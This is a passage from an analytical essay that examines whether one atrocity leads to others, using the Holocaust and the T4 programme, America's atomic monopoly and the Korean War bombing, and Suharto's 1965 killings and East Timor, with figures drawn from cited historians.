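The killing accelerated as the categories of victims widened. According to the University of Oregon's *The Jäger Report (1 December 1941)*, the unit killed 4,400 people in July and 47,906 in August. In Panevėžys, it shot 294 Jewish men and 26 Jewish women in late July. It returned four weeks later and killed more than 7,500 people, in a single day according to the list.

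Growing used to murder may well have made the August shootings easier for the men, but it can't account for the scale of the killing. The Einsatzgruppen started with little more than 3,000 men. By the end of July, Tejeda Barros reports, members of the Order Police and the Waffen-SS had brought the force to about 20,000, and the killers also relied on Lithuanian and other local auxiliaries. Somebody in authority had to send those reinforcements. Tejeda Barros cites the historian Christopher Browning, who dates the decision to murder all Soviet Jews to the middle of July.

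The Nazis had also defined their enemy before the invasion. In March 1941, three months before it began, Hitler told his generals to expect a war without mercy against a "Jewish Bolshevik" opponent. In August, that label came to cover more people. In July the unit might have claimed that it was shooting men who could fight. By October, Jäger was explaining the murder of 818 children and more than a thousand adults in Kaunas as punishment for a shot fired at a German policeman in the ghetto.

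### What T4 gave the death camps

In mid-August 1941 Himmler became aware that shooting women and children was affecting his men psychologically. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Einsatzgruppen*, he ordered experiments with other methods of killing, which drew on the "euthanasia" programme and produced vans that used their own exhaust fumes to gas people.

On 24 August Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing of patients in Germany, which left T4's specialists without work. One of them, the chemist August Becker, later said that Himmler wanted to use them for large-scale gassing in the East. In testimony that JewishGen reproduces, Viktor Brack, a senior T4 official, said that Bouhler asked him to send the men to Odilo Globocnik, the SS and police leader in Lublin, partly to keep them available for a new euthanasia programme after the war. Brack claimed he thought they would work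 in labour camps. He had an obvious interest in denying that he knew more, but he had no reason to invent plans for a second programme, so that part of his testimony is easier to believe.

Globocnik directed Operation Reinhard, the plan to murder about two million Jews in the General Government, a large part of occupied Poland. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Operation Reinhard (Einsatz Reinhard)* sets out what T4 contributed to its three death camps, Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka:

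- **Staff.** The overwhelming majority of the German personnel came from T4, including every commandant. They wore SS uniforms in Poland, but T4's office in Berlin still handled their pay and leave.
- **Method.** Christian Wirth, who had played a leading part in T4, managed the building of the camps. He kept carbon monoxide as the poison but produced it with large engines, so the camps did not depend on bottled gas.
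- **Deception.** Officials called the deportations "resettlement", and the gas chambers again passed for showers. After closing Belzec and Treblinka, the SS planted crops and built a manor house on each site to make it look like a farm.

About 1.5 million Jews died in the three camps. But T4 does not explain the whole Holocaust. The Einsatzgruppen had shot hundreds of thousands of people before Belzec opened in March 1942, and Auschwitz used a different gas, Zyklon B. T4 probably made the murder of Polish Jews faster and easier to hide, but the regime was already shooting whole communities and could have gone on killing without T4.

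Later, fear of the victims also played a part. Prisoners at Treblinka and Sobibor rose against their guards in 1943, and Himmler expected more revolts, so that November he had the remaining Jewish forced labourers in the Lublin District shot, some 42,000 people in two days. These prisoners were a real danger to the SS because they had every reason to think it would kill them anyway. Most of the German camp staff then moved to Trieste to fight partisans and hunt the Jews of German-occupied Italy.

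### Rival officials and vague orders

The German historian Hans Mommsen called the process "cumulative radicalisation". In *The concept of “cumulative radicalisation”*, Kershaw (1995) explains that forces within the regime kept pushing one another towards more extreme measures, and it became increasingly hard to divert them.

Mommsen (1997), in *Prof. Hans Mommsen*, an interview at the Yad Vashem memorial in Jerusalem, said that Hitler had let orderly government decay, so party chiefs and ministers had no committee for settling disputes. Rivals each claimed that Hitler had told them what they wanted to hear. In his account, business, the army or the civil service could block the party's radicals in most areas of policy, but hardly anyone with influence defended the Jews. The radicals therefore concentrated on persecuting Jews, and Hitler shielded them from the courts when they broke the law.

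Nazi measures then created emergencies that seemed to call for harsher measures. In autumn 1938 the Gestapo, the political police, tried to push 16,000 Polish Jews over the border, but Polish officials refused to take them. Mommsen thought the regime's wish to make up for this humiliation helped explain why it responded with a nationwide pogrom after a young Jew shot a German diplomat in Paris. Later, the regime tried to force Jews to emigrate while conquering countries where millions more of them lived. It packed them into ghettos without enough food, and the resulting misery in Lodz led officials to consider killing those who could not work. The deported Soviet peasants had become a threat in much the same way.

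Kershaw explained why so many officials joined in without detailed orders, using a phrase from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, an agriculture official. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly dictate everything from above, so everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer", and that whoever did it well would one day see his work suddenly become law. Hitler supplied broad aims. For example, he told his governors in annexed Poland that he asked only for their territories to be completely German within ten years. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, then competed to achieve this first.

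Greiser's letters show that he treated permission to murder Jews as permission to murder Poles as well. In May 1942 he wrote to Himmler about the "special treatment", meaning murder, of 100,000 Jews in his territory, and recommended also killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. When others thought that Hitler should decide about the Poles, Greiser answered that there was no need to ask, since Hitler had already let him use his own judgement about the Jews. Greiser had learned that such proposals were welcome, which explains his recommendation about the Poles without assuming paranoia.

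The process could also continue after a senior leader wanted it to stop. Mommsen noted that when Himmler tried to stop the murder of the Jews late in 1944, Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, carried on. By contrast, a decree had been enough for Stalin to stop his mass operations.

Competition for Hitler's approval does not by itself explain why officials proposed murder, since they could have competed to build motorways or save money instead. They proposed murder because they had a fair idea of what he wanted, and both Mommsen and Kershaw accept that his hatred of the Jews was indispensable.

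### Did the aims come first?

Historians known as intentionalists see that hatred as the main explanation. In their view, Hitler planned to exterminate the Jews and used the war to do it. Their best-known evidence is his speech of 30 January 1939, in which he threatened that another world war would end in the destruction of the Jews in Europe. Tejeda Barros similarly argues that the regime was carrying out a genocidal idea Hitler had announced in advance, though she accepts that it reached its decisions in stages during 1941.

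Mommsen read the speech differently, concluding that the threat was meant to make Western governments pay for Jewish refugees. In the same passage, Hitler said that the world had enough room for a Jewish state, and Hermann Göring's envoy was still negotiating emigration in London. Mommsen also pointed out that similar threats were common in antisemitic politics and that few people at the time, Jews included, took this one literally.

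The emigration policy is hard to reconcile with a fixed plan for murder, since a government that intends to kill a whole group does not usually spend years driving its members out of reach. But the intentionalists are right that Hitler's target hardly changed. He wanted the Jews gone in both 1933 and 1942, though his method changed from forced emigration to murder.

By 1997 Mommsen himself said the two schools had largely merged. The German historian Peter Longerich, whose *Holocaust* appeared in English in 2010, is a good example of where the argument has settled. He rejects the search for one decisive order and describes a series of escalations between 1939 and 1942, in which leaders in Berlin and their men in the field pushed each other to go further. He also treats the removal of the Jews as a central aim of the regime throughout, and so gives ideology a larger role than Mommsen did.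 Historians still disagree about dates. Browning puts the decision for the rest of German-occupied Europe in early October 1941, while Mommsen leaned towards spring 1942 and admitted that few colleagues agreed with him.

This history gives mixed support to the claim that one atrocity leads to others. The Nazis were hostile to Jews and disabled people before they killed anyone, as a selection effect would predict. But most of the leadership does not seem to have begun with a plan for gas chambers. Officials arrived at that method through earlier killings, learning from each one what was technically possible and what Hitler would approve.

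### What the protests of 1941 stopped

T4 had become an open secret by 1941. On 3 August Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced it from the pulpit. The regime's leaders did not arrest him because they feared the public reaction to jailing a popular bishop. Three weeks later Hitler ordered a halt to the programme. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Murder of People with Disabilities* attributes the order to mounting criticism, but protest may not have been the only reason, since the programme had by then reached roughly the number of deaths its planners had first aimed for.

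The halt ended the mass transport of German patients to the gas chambers, but the killing of children continued, and so did the gassing of concentration camp prisoners, about 5,000 of whom died at the Bernburg centre alone. It did not protect patients in the East either. Jäger's list records the shooting of 544 mentally ill people, 48 of them children, at Aglona in Latvia two days before Hitler's order.

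In August 1942 doctors and nurses in Germany started killing adult patients again, by injection, overdose and starvation. They worked in many ordinary institutions, so there were no longer buses for neighbours to notice, and local officials set the pace. The victims now included old people, foreign forced labourers and Germans injured in air raids. The museum estimates that 250,000 people died in all phases of the programme, while Yad Vashem gives figures of 200,000 and 275,000 from different sources. On any of these estimates, most victims died outside the operation that Hitler halted.

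Himmler remarked that the SS would have handled T4 without "useless uproar". According to Mommsen, the party chancellery told its officials in 1942 to prepare Germans for harsh measures against the Jews, then withdrew the instruction and told them to say that the Jews were going east to work. When Greiser proposed killing Poles who had tuberculosis, some officials objected that it would be hard to keep secret and pointed to the effect T4 had had in Germany.

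Protest was most likely to succeed when the victims had German relatives who would complain. The Catholic Church, which spoke up for patients, made no comparable protest for the Jews. One exception was a protest in Berlin's Rosenstrasse in early 1943, when families gathered in the street because the Gestapo was holding hundreds of Jews with non-Jewish spouses. The Gestapo released the prisoners. Mommsen credited the protest with their release, although other historians doubt that the Gestapo had meant to deport them.

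### Terror at home

For most Germans, severe domestic repression came before the mass killing. The Nazi regime broke the Communists, Social Democrats and trade unions in its first years, and by 1936, according to Reviews in History, it had more or less silenced the opposition and won broad support. This repression helped to remove the people who might have resisted the killing. The sequence does not fit the idea that atrocity makes a ruler turn on his own people, which would predict much more repression at home after 1941.

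Robert Gellately and Eric Johnson, two historians who worked through local Gestapo files, agree that this terror was selective but differ over who chose the victims. Gellately argued in *Backing Hitler* (2001) that the Gestapo had too few officers to watch everyone and depended on tips from the public. Many informers were pursuing private quarrels, and many other Germans approved of the police and the camps as long as they dealt with outsiders. Johnson, in *Nazi Terror* (1999), thought this made the Gestapo look too passive. In the Rhineland files he found officers who pursued Jews, Communists and Jehovah's Witnesses ruthlessly on their own initiative, but often let other Germans off with a warning for joking about Hitler or listening to foreign radio.

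The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a denunciation did most harm when it named somebody the Gestapo already wanted. On either account, Germans outside the persecuted groups could usually stay safe by conforming, whereas a loyal Soviet official in 1937 could not count on that. Mommsen's description of the 1938 pogrom shows how selective persecution helped the regime. He describes people who were disgusted by the violence on the night of 9 November but applauded the next day when the Gestapo arrested 20,000 Jews, because those arrests looked legal.

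Hitler's treatment of his own followers contrasts even more sharply with Stalin's. Kershaw finds only two faint parallels to the Soviet purges. In 1934 Hitler ordered the killing of the leaders of the SA, the party's militia, but he agreed to it late and reluctantly, after Himmler and Göring had pressed for it. In 1944 he took savage revenge for an attempt on his life, mostly against people who had actually opposed him. When he heard of Stalin's purges in 1937, he thought Stalin must be mad.

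Kershaw's explanation is that Hitler was more secure than Stalin. Stalin had risen through a party whose doctrine existed independently of him, so a rival could claim to interpret it better. In the Nazi party, Hitler's will was the doctrine, so no one could challenge him by appealing to it. He was also popular for most of his rule, and he believed in the loyalty of his old comrades, whereas Stalin doubted even his closest supporters. Until late in the war, Hitler therefore showed little sign of the dictator's dilemma. He directed his suspicion at an imaginary Jewish conspiracy instead.

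Terror became much less selective only towards the end of the war. Military courts had executed many thousands of German soldiers by the time it was over, and Gellately describes how the violence spread to ordinary civilians in the last months. Party officials, SS men and summary courts shot or hanged deserters, people who talked of defeat and villagers who put out white flags. By then the regime had been murdering Jews for more than three years without turning on the German population in this way, so the approach of the Allied armies explains the change better than the earlier atrocities do.

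## The United States after 1945: sole control of the atomic bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945, when it dropped two on Japanese cities, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. This is the closest example of how a state behaves when it has just used a transformative weapon on cities and no rival can retaliate with the same weapon. The United States has never used an atomic bomb in war again. But by 1953 its air force had wrecked most of North Korea's cities with ordinary bombs and napalm, and its government had begun checking the loyalty of millions of its employees.

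### The dispute over Hiroshima and Nagasaki

People still disagree about whether the two bombings were atrocities. The Hiroshima bomb killed 80,000 people instantly. Defenders say that both cities had military value, that Japan had not surrendered, and that an invasion or a long blockade might have killed far more people, including Japanese civilians. Critics answer that Japan was already close to defeat, that most of the dead were civilians, and that the planners knew they would be. According to Teaching American History, the committee that advised the secretary of war on the bomb recommended dropping it without warning on a military site or war plant surrounded by homes.

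One atrocity can lead to another even if the government had good reasons for the first. A government that has killed tens of thousands of civilians can grow used to such killing or fear revenge for it. American bombers had already been burning Japanese cities for months before Hiroshima, and a single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed roughly 100,000 people.

### Truman and the third bomb

The order of 25 July 1945, reproduced in OSTI's *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)*, listed four target cities and authorised further attacks with additional bombs "as soon as made ready", so commanders did not have to ask President Harry Truman again. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported in a memo that a third bomb would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. According to the Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves,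 August 1945* (2023), the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote on the memo that the bomb was not to be released over Japan without the president's express authority.

That same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people "too horrible" and disliked killing "all those kids" (quoted in Wellerstein, 2018, *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*).

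This is the opposite of habituation, but Truman's horror had limits. Japan had offered to surrender that day on one condition, so he risked little by waiting. On 14 August, when the surrender was still not settled, he told a British diplomat that he saw no alternative to an atomic attack on Tokyo. More than 800 bombers attacked Japan with conventional bombs in the last hours of the war.

In *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Wellerstein argues that Truman took no real part in the decision to use the bomb and did not understand what it would do. Truman's diary for 25 July 1945 supports this, since he wrote that the targets would be soldiers and sailors, not women and children. Wellerstein thinks that Truman afterwards associated the bomb with "murder" and "slaughter" and wanted nobody to use it again. If so, the killing made him less willing to repeat it. However, Truman always defended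 the bombings in public, so this reading rests largely on what he wrote and said in private.

After the war, Truman gave the bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, a decision that Wellerstein says shocked the military. Officers pressed hard to get them back in 1948, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Truman refused, telling them that the bomb was not a military weapon and was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people.

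### How many bombs there were

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official stockpile totals. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a collection of historical statistics, gives higher totals.

| Year | Official total | Gartner's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
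| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Weeks after Nagasaki, the air force told Groves that it wanted at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. The stockpile did not pass the lower figure until 1949, the year the monopoly ended. The early stockpile totals also overstate how many bombs the United States could have used. In spring 1947 no bomb in the stockpile was fully assembled, and in 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry one.

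### The case for attacking first

Everyone involved knew that the monopoly would end, and some people concluded that the United States should start a preventive war before it did. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, whereas it launches a pre-emptive attack because it expects to be attacked imminently. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, was one of the best-known advocates of preventive war. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* retells his case as a story in which a scientist proposes giving the rival power an ultimatum to accept inspectors or be destroyed. A reader objected that the inspections could never stop, and that the United States would also have had to impose them on its allies and every future rival.

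The idea was common in the armed forces. Gentile, a military historian, writes that it influenced postwar planning but that leaders were often cryptic about it, because Americans did not like to think of themselves as striking first.

The most surprising advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. Scholars still argue over what he proposed. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates three positions:

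- The West should attack the Soviet Union, whatever it does.
- The West should threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepts international control of atomic energy, and it will probably accept.
- The West should make the same threat, although the Soviet Union will probably refuse.

Perkins finds that Russell never held the first position. In September 1945 Russell wrote to a friend that he "should not dream of advocating" an American war to set up a world empire. He publicly held the second position from 1945 to 1947. In December 1947 he told an audience that the West should form an alliance, invite Russia to join and threaten war if it refused. He was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce".

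In a letter of May 1948, published by McMaster University's archive as *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*, Russell no longer expected the Russians to yield without war. He predicted that they would overrun Western Europe and send most of its educated people to die in labour camps. He also predicted that the first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe because Russia was out of reach. He wrote, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while."

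In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, the philosopher David Blitz defends Russell, arguing that the threat was meant to prevent a war and that Russell gave it up when circumstances changed. That is a fair account of Russell's aim, but anyone who makes such a threat must be prepared to carry it out. Russell acknowledged this in a 1959 BBC interview, saying that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". When the interviewer asked whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied, according to The Spectator (1996), that it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it.

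Russell had no part in bombing Japan and commanded no army, so neither guilt nor habit can explain his views. He reasoned that only one side had the weapon, the other soon would, and the chance to impose a settlement was disappearing. A temporary lead in a transformative technology can therefore tempt people to start a war even if nobody has yet committed an atrocity.

### Why Truman's government refused

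*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950, gives the official reasons for not attacking the Soviet Union first. It estimates that an atomic attack would not force the Soviet government to surrender and that the Soviet army could still take most or all of Eurasia. It also says that a surprise attack would repel many Americans, that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive", and that the victors would find it hard to build a stable international order afterwards. It makes an exception if a Soviet attack is already on its way.

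According to Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a committee in 1948 to judge what an atomic offensive could achieve. The committee reported in May 1949 that attacking 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. American officers were thus planning, if war came, to destroy 35 times as many cities with atomic bombs as the United States had in 1945.

Talk of preventive war peaked after the United States had lost its monopoly. In 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called for considering a "war of aggression for peace", and the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for saying that he could destroy Russia's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Time's *Background For War* (1950) put the Soviet stockpile at between 10 and 60 bombs and pointed out that Anderson could not hope to find those already made and hidden.

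### Korea: other weapons, the same kind of target

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and China sent troops to help the North that autumn. On 30 November Truman told reporters that he was actively considering using the atomic bomb and that commanders in the field would decide when to use it. *Containing the Atom* (Pauly, 2010) says this statement was untrue, but it so alarmed the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he went to Washington to argue against using the bomb. History News Network reports that American commanders could not find practical military targets for the bomb, and that John Emmerson, a State Department adviser, warned that using it would seriously damage the country's "moral position".

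The air force used conventional weapons instead. At first Washington refused requests to burn North Korean cities. In November 1950, as Chinese troops entered the war, General Douglas MacArthur ordered his airmen to destroy every factory, city and village between the front and the Chinese border. By the armistice of July 1953, American aircraft had dropped about 635,000 tons of bombs on Korea, more than in the whole Pacific theatre of the Second World War, as well as over 30,000 tons of napalm. The air force judged that it had at least half destroyed 18 of the North's 22 main cities. Estimates of civilian deaths vary widely but run to hundreds of thousands.

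An order to destroy every village is hard to describe as anything but deliberate violence against civilians, even if its purpose was to deny an army shelter and supplies. Korea is therefore the best evidence in this case that one atrocity leads to others. The organisation that bombed Korea had also bombed Japan, with some of the same people. Emmett O'Donnell, who commanded the heavy bombers in Korea in 1950, had led the first big raid on Tokyo in 1944. Habituation probably explains why burning cities was such a familiar option, but it explains the timing less well, because the limits on bombing held for months and gave way when the Americans began to lose. The bombing also stopped with the armistice, as one would expect if it was a tool for fighting the war.

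Korea also shows that the restraint Hiroshima had produced was limited to nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) argues that deterrence cannot fully explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945, and that a norm against them helps to explain it. American officials felt constrained by this norm. In October 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that the government must somehow "remove the taboo". But the taboo did little for the people of Pyongyang, whom the air force could bomb with conventional weapons without breaking it.

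### Loyalty at home

In March 1947 Truman ordered a loyalty check on every civilian employee of the federal government. By 1956, under his programme and the stricter one that Dwight Eisenhower introduced in 1953, officials had screened more than five million people. Historians estimate that officials dismissed about 2,700 and that another 12,000 resigned, but the investigations frightened many more. Employees could lose their jobs for belonging to a listed organisation, and often could not find out who had accused them. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard for dismissal to reasonable doubt about an employee's loyalty. Congressional committees and Senator Joseph McCarthy, who became famous in February 1950 by claiming that Communists filled the State Department, carried the search into universities, unions and film studios.

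Some of the enemies were real. Soviet agents had penetrated the bomb project, and one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, confessed in January 1950. American codebreakers deciphered Soviet cables that pointed to some 350 people in the United States with secret ties to Soviet intelligence. But most of the people who lost their jobs were not spies, and many of them were invented enemies by the definition used for the other cases.

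The use of the bomb on Japan explains very little of this repression. The House committee that investigated "un-American" activities dated from 1938, and the law that prosecutors used to jail Communist leaders dated from 1940. In 1942, three years before Hiroshima, the government had interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, a much harsher measure than the loyalty programme. Soviet defectors exposed spy rings in 1945, and the Republicans won Congress in November 1946 after accusing the Democrats of being soft on Communism. That same month, Truman appointed the commission that designed the loyalty programme.

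Possessing the bomb contributed to the repression because it gave the government a secret worth stealing, and losing the monopoly made people look for traitors. Both could have happened even if the United States had never bombed a city. American officials also showed little fear of revenge from Japan, which soon became an ally, whereas Stalin had feared the peasants he deported. The bombings may still have added to the danger, since Stalin sharply sped up his own bomb project two weeks after Hiroshima. But the project already existed, and he would hardly have dropped it if the Americans had only tested their bomb.

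The repression never became a purge like Stalin's. The Senate censured McCarthy in 1954, and in 1956 and 1957 the Supreme Court limited the dismissals and prosecutions.

### What held the United States back

Elections and law did more to limit repression at home than to prevent atomic war, though the election of 1946 had helped to start the loyalty programme. In August 1945, about 85% of Americans polled by Gallup approved of the atomic bombings. NSC 68 predicted that the public would "probably rally" behind a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, despite their moral objections. The law gave civilians custody of the bombs but in practice left the decision to use them to the president alone, so a different president might have decided differently under the same institutions.

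*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, judges that moral aversion to starting a war was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its monopoly. An article at War on the Rocks accepts that a taboo exists but argues that national interest and domestic politics have influenced decisions about nuclear weapons much more. Tannenwald herself notes that theorists who explain behaviour by interests can also account for a taboo, because a convention against such destructive weapons is clearly in everyone's interest.

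The years of the monopoly cannot settle this argument, because the United States had both moral and practical reasons not to attack. The next few years are a better test. The official stockpile rose from 299 bombs in 1950 to 1,169 in 1953, far more than the Soviet Union had, and the United States still did not attack, so a shortage of bombs was not the whole explanation. This test is imperfect too, because by then the Soviet Union could retaliate, at least against Western Europe.

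This limits what the case can show about an actor with a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in his book on advanced AI, *Superintelligence* (2014), meant an advantage large enough for complete world domination. The United States had nothing close to that in the late 1940s. The Soviet Union had lost much of its industry and territory to Germany in 1941–42 and still won the war. It could have responded to the loss of several cities by occupying Western Europe. Not starting a war that was likely to be long and terrible was a much smaller sacrifice for Truman than giving up an easy victory would have been.

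In the blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale suggests that an advantage should count as decisive only if its owner also has the political will to use it. This definition makes sense for assessing threats, but it would make restraint impossible to study, since an actor that held back on principle would by definition never have had the advantage. Bostrom's definition is more useful here because it separates ability from willingness, so one can ask whether conscience alone would have restrained Truman if the war had been easy to win. His known objections were to killing women and children, and he might have objected less to a weapon that could disarm a rival without destroying its cities.

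## Indonesia under Suharto: mass killing without a spiral of purges

In roughly six months from October 1965, the Indonesian army and its civilian allies killed at least half a million people, most of them members or supporters of the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI). Major General Suharto led the campaign and then ruled for more than thirty years. Like Agathocles in Machiavelli's story, he destroyed his rivals at the start and kept power long afterward. He never turned on his own generals as Stalin did, but his army killed on a large scale again, above all in East Timor.

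### The pretext

By 1965 the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI) had about 3.5 million members, and its affiliated unions, women's groups and peasant leagues had another 20 million. It was a legal party and had influence with President Sukarno. The army's leaders had seen it as a mortal danger since 1948, when they crushed a PKI-backed revolt in the Javanese town of Madiun.

Early on 1 October 1965, a group of junior officers calling themselves the 30 September Movement kidnapped and killed six generals, claiming the generals were planning a coup. Suharto took command of the armed forces that morning and, according to The Jakarta Post's *55 years of impunity* (2020), refused to step down when Sukarno told him to. He quickly put down the movement and blamed the whole PKI for it.

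The accusation had some basis. The PKI's clandestine Special Bureau had supported the officers, according to Winward's review of *Buried Histories*, a 2020 book by the historian John Roosa. But almost none of the party's millions of followers knew about the plot. The army invented the nationwide armed uprising it described, though the PKI was a real rival for power.

Army newspapers falsely reported that communist women had castrated the generals. Soldiers also tortured thousands of civilians who knew nothing about the kidnappings, which made the imaginary uprising seem real. Roosa writes that propaganda and torture created a "delusional reality" for the killers themselves. Stalin's interrogators had produced false evidence in much the same way, but in Indonesia the accusations did not spread from the left to Suharto's own supporters.

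### Who directed the killing

For decades the government called the massacres a spontaneous outburst of popular anger. Early journalists often agreed, and the first scholars to study the killings blamed a society so divided that people felt they had to kill or be killed, according to *New Directions in the Historiography of Indonesia's Mass Killings, 1965–66*. Later researchers concluded that the army played a much larger part.

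Robinson (2017), in *Down to the Very Roots*, compared regions and found that the timing of the killings closely followed the politics of the local military commander:

| Region | Local commander | Start of mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| Aceh | Firmly anti-communist, with loyal troops | Early October 1965 |
| North Sumatra | Sympathetic to the left; lost his post on 29 October | A few days after his removal |
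| East Java | Seen as a Sukarno supporter, with few troops; lost his post as the killings began | Early November |
| Bali | Supported Sukarno; the army sidelined him | December |
| Flores | Reluctant; lost his post | February 1966 |
| West Java | Anti-communist but loyal to Sukarno; chose mass arrests | Relatively few killings |

Bali had bitter conflicts over land in October 1965, yet hardly anyone was killed there for two months. The killing escalated within days of the arrival of the RPKAD, the army's para-commandos, and about 80,000 people died in a little over three months. That the massacres began only after a change of commander suggests that popular anger was not enough to cause them. Winward's review mentions one officer, in Riau on Sumatra, who refused orders to massacre his prisoners and was too well entrenched for his superiors to replace.

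The army left much of the killing to militias, many of them the youth wings of Muslim and nationalist parties. Sarwo Edhie, who commanded the RPKAD, told a journalist that his men gave civilians "two or three days' training, then sent them out to kill communists". The army also provided guns, trucks and lists of names. Robinson accepts that militia members had motives of their own, including religious belief, anger and fear. Eickhoff, van Klinken and Robinson write in *1965 Today* (2017) that the exact relationship between the army and civilian groups is probably the most important open question. They are puzzled that so many Indonesians seemed to endorse the violence, when similar campaigns in Argentina and Thailand had little popular support.

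The most direct evidence of orders comes from Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra. In 2010 the historian Jess Melvin asked for some files at the former intelligence agency's archive there and received a box of 3,000 pages of secret military documents. Melvin (2017), in *Mechanics of Mass Murder*, uses them to reconstruct the campaign:

1. At midnight on 1 October, the army's commander for Sumatra ordered all soldiers to "completely annihilate" the movement "to the roots".
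2. On 4 October, Aceh's military and civilian leaders declared it mandatory for the public to help.
3. From 7 October, the provincial commander, Ishak Djuarsa, toured the districts. Witnesses remember him telling crowds to kill communists or face punishment themselves. Public killings broke out after his visits.
4. On 14 October, Djuarsa set up a "War Room". Soldiers and militias then began taking prisoners by truck to killing sites and murdering them there.

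The first order does not prove that the army had already decided to murder civilians, because it named the 30 September Movement, and any army might talk of annihilating mutineers. The later steps are much stronger evidence of such a decision. Melvin herself thinks the army may not have foreseen how many people it would kill.

The campaign's mass arrests also led to escalation. They filled the jails, and the army in Aceh then had to decide what to do with the prisoners. It chose to kill them, much as officials in Lodz considered killing Jews whom they had confined without enough food. But the arrests did not force this choice, since the commander in West Java held his prisoners in camps and told British officials that "it was not always necessary for blood to show".

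Nobody knows the total number of deaths. Harff's table gives 500,000 to 1,000,000. Eickhoff and colleagues estimate about half a million between 1965 and 1968, with perhaps another million people detained without trial. The army in Aceh recorded 1,941 killings, but its count covers only the public phase, before the secret executions of prisoners. The killings were a politicide by Harff's definition, but Melvin prefers to call them genocide, partly because the army also condemned its victims as atheists.

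### Why no purge followed

The killing slowed in March 1966, when the army forced Sukarno to hand over emergency powers and banned the PKI. Smaller massacres continued into 1968, when the army launched the Trisula operation against accused communists who had fled to South Blitar in East Java. After that Suharto had no organised rival on the left. The killing largely ended when the army had what it wanted, as the view of violence as a tool predicts.

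The army did dismiss or arrest left-wing soldiers, but as part of the original campaign. Suharto kept Sukarno confined until Sukarno died in 1970, but did not put him on trial. Generals who became too popular or too critical usually lost their commands and received an ambassadorship, a company or a pension. Sarwo Edhie, for example, became ambassador to South Korea. When fifty prominent Indonesians, including several retired generals, signed a petition against Suharto in 1980, the government stopped them from travelling abroad and damaged their businesses, but did not execute them.

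One reason may be Suharto's modest aims. He was closer to Wintrobe's tin-pot dictator, who is content to stay in office and enjoy it, than to the totalitarian. He also had the money to buy loyalty, especially once oil prices rose in the 1970s. He held controlled elections, which his party, Golkar, always won nationally, though a Muslim party beat it in Jakarta in 1977. Gehlbach and colleagues found that such elections can ease the dictator's dilemma.

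About 30,000 people were still held without charge in prisons or labour camps in the late 1970s, and the government had released most of them by the end of 1979. This also suggests that Suharto was not becoming more frightened every year, since he would then hardly have let them go. But he acted under pressure from human rights organisations and the American president, Jimmy Carter, so he may have still feared the prisoners and released them because holding them had become damaging.

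### East Timor

East Timor was a Portuguese colony until a 1974 revolution in Lisbon led Portugal to start withdrawing from its empire. A left-leaning independence movement, Fretilin, won a short civil war and declared independence in November 1975. Indonesia's generals called Fretilin communist, and their troops invaded on 7 December.

East Timor's truth commission, which reported in 2005, estimated that the conflict caused at least 102,800 deaths between 1974 and 1999, in a population of perhaps 650,000 at the start. About 18,600 people were killed or disappeared, and about 84,200 more died of hunger and illness than would have in peacetime. The commission thought the total might be as high as 183,000. It blamed Indonesian forces and their local auxiliaries for most of the killings, though Fretilin and other Timorese parties had also murdered people. Hunger was worst in the late 1970s,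 when the Indonesian army drove villagers out of the mountains and held them in camps with too little food.

Thaler (2012), in *Foreshadowing Future Slaughter*, calls Suharto's government a "repeat offender" and finds parallels in the actors, tactics and language of the 1965 killings and the campaign in East Timor. Thaler argues that because nobody punished the killers of 1965, they stayed in power and concluded that such methods were acceptable and effective. Suharto's meeting with the visiting American president, Gerald Ford, on the eve of the invasion supports this. Suharto asked for understanding if Indonesia took drastic action, and Ford assured him that the United States would not press him on the issue. The United States and Britain had already helped Suharto in 1965, when they wanted the PKI destroyed. Even after East Timor voted for independence, the only people convicted of crimes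 there were East Timorese members of Indonesian-run militias, according to a survivor writing in Common Dreams (2016).

Impunity explains why Suharto thought he could get away with another atrocity, but not why he wanted East Timor. He would have had no occasion to invade if Portugal had stayed. The invasion also came ten years after the first massacres, a long gap if killing by itself creates pressure for more killing.

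### The Petrus killings and Aceh

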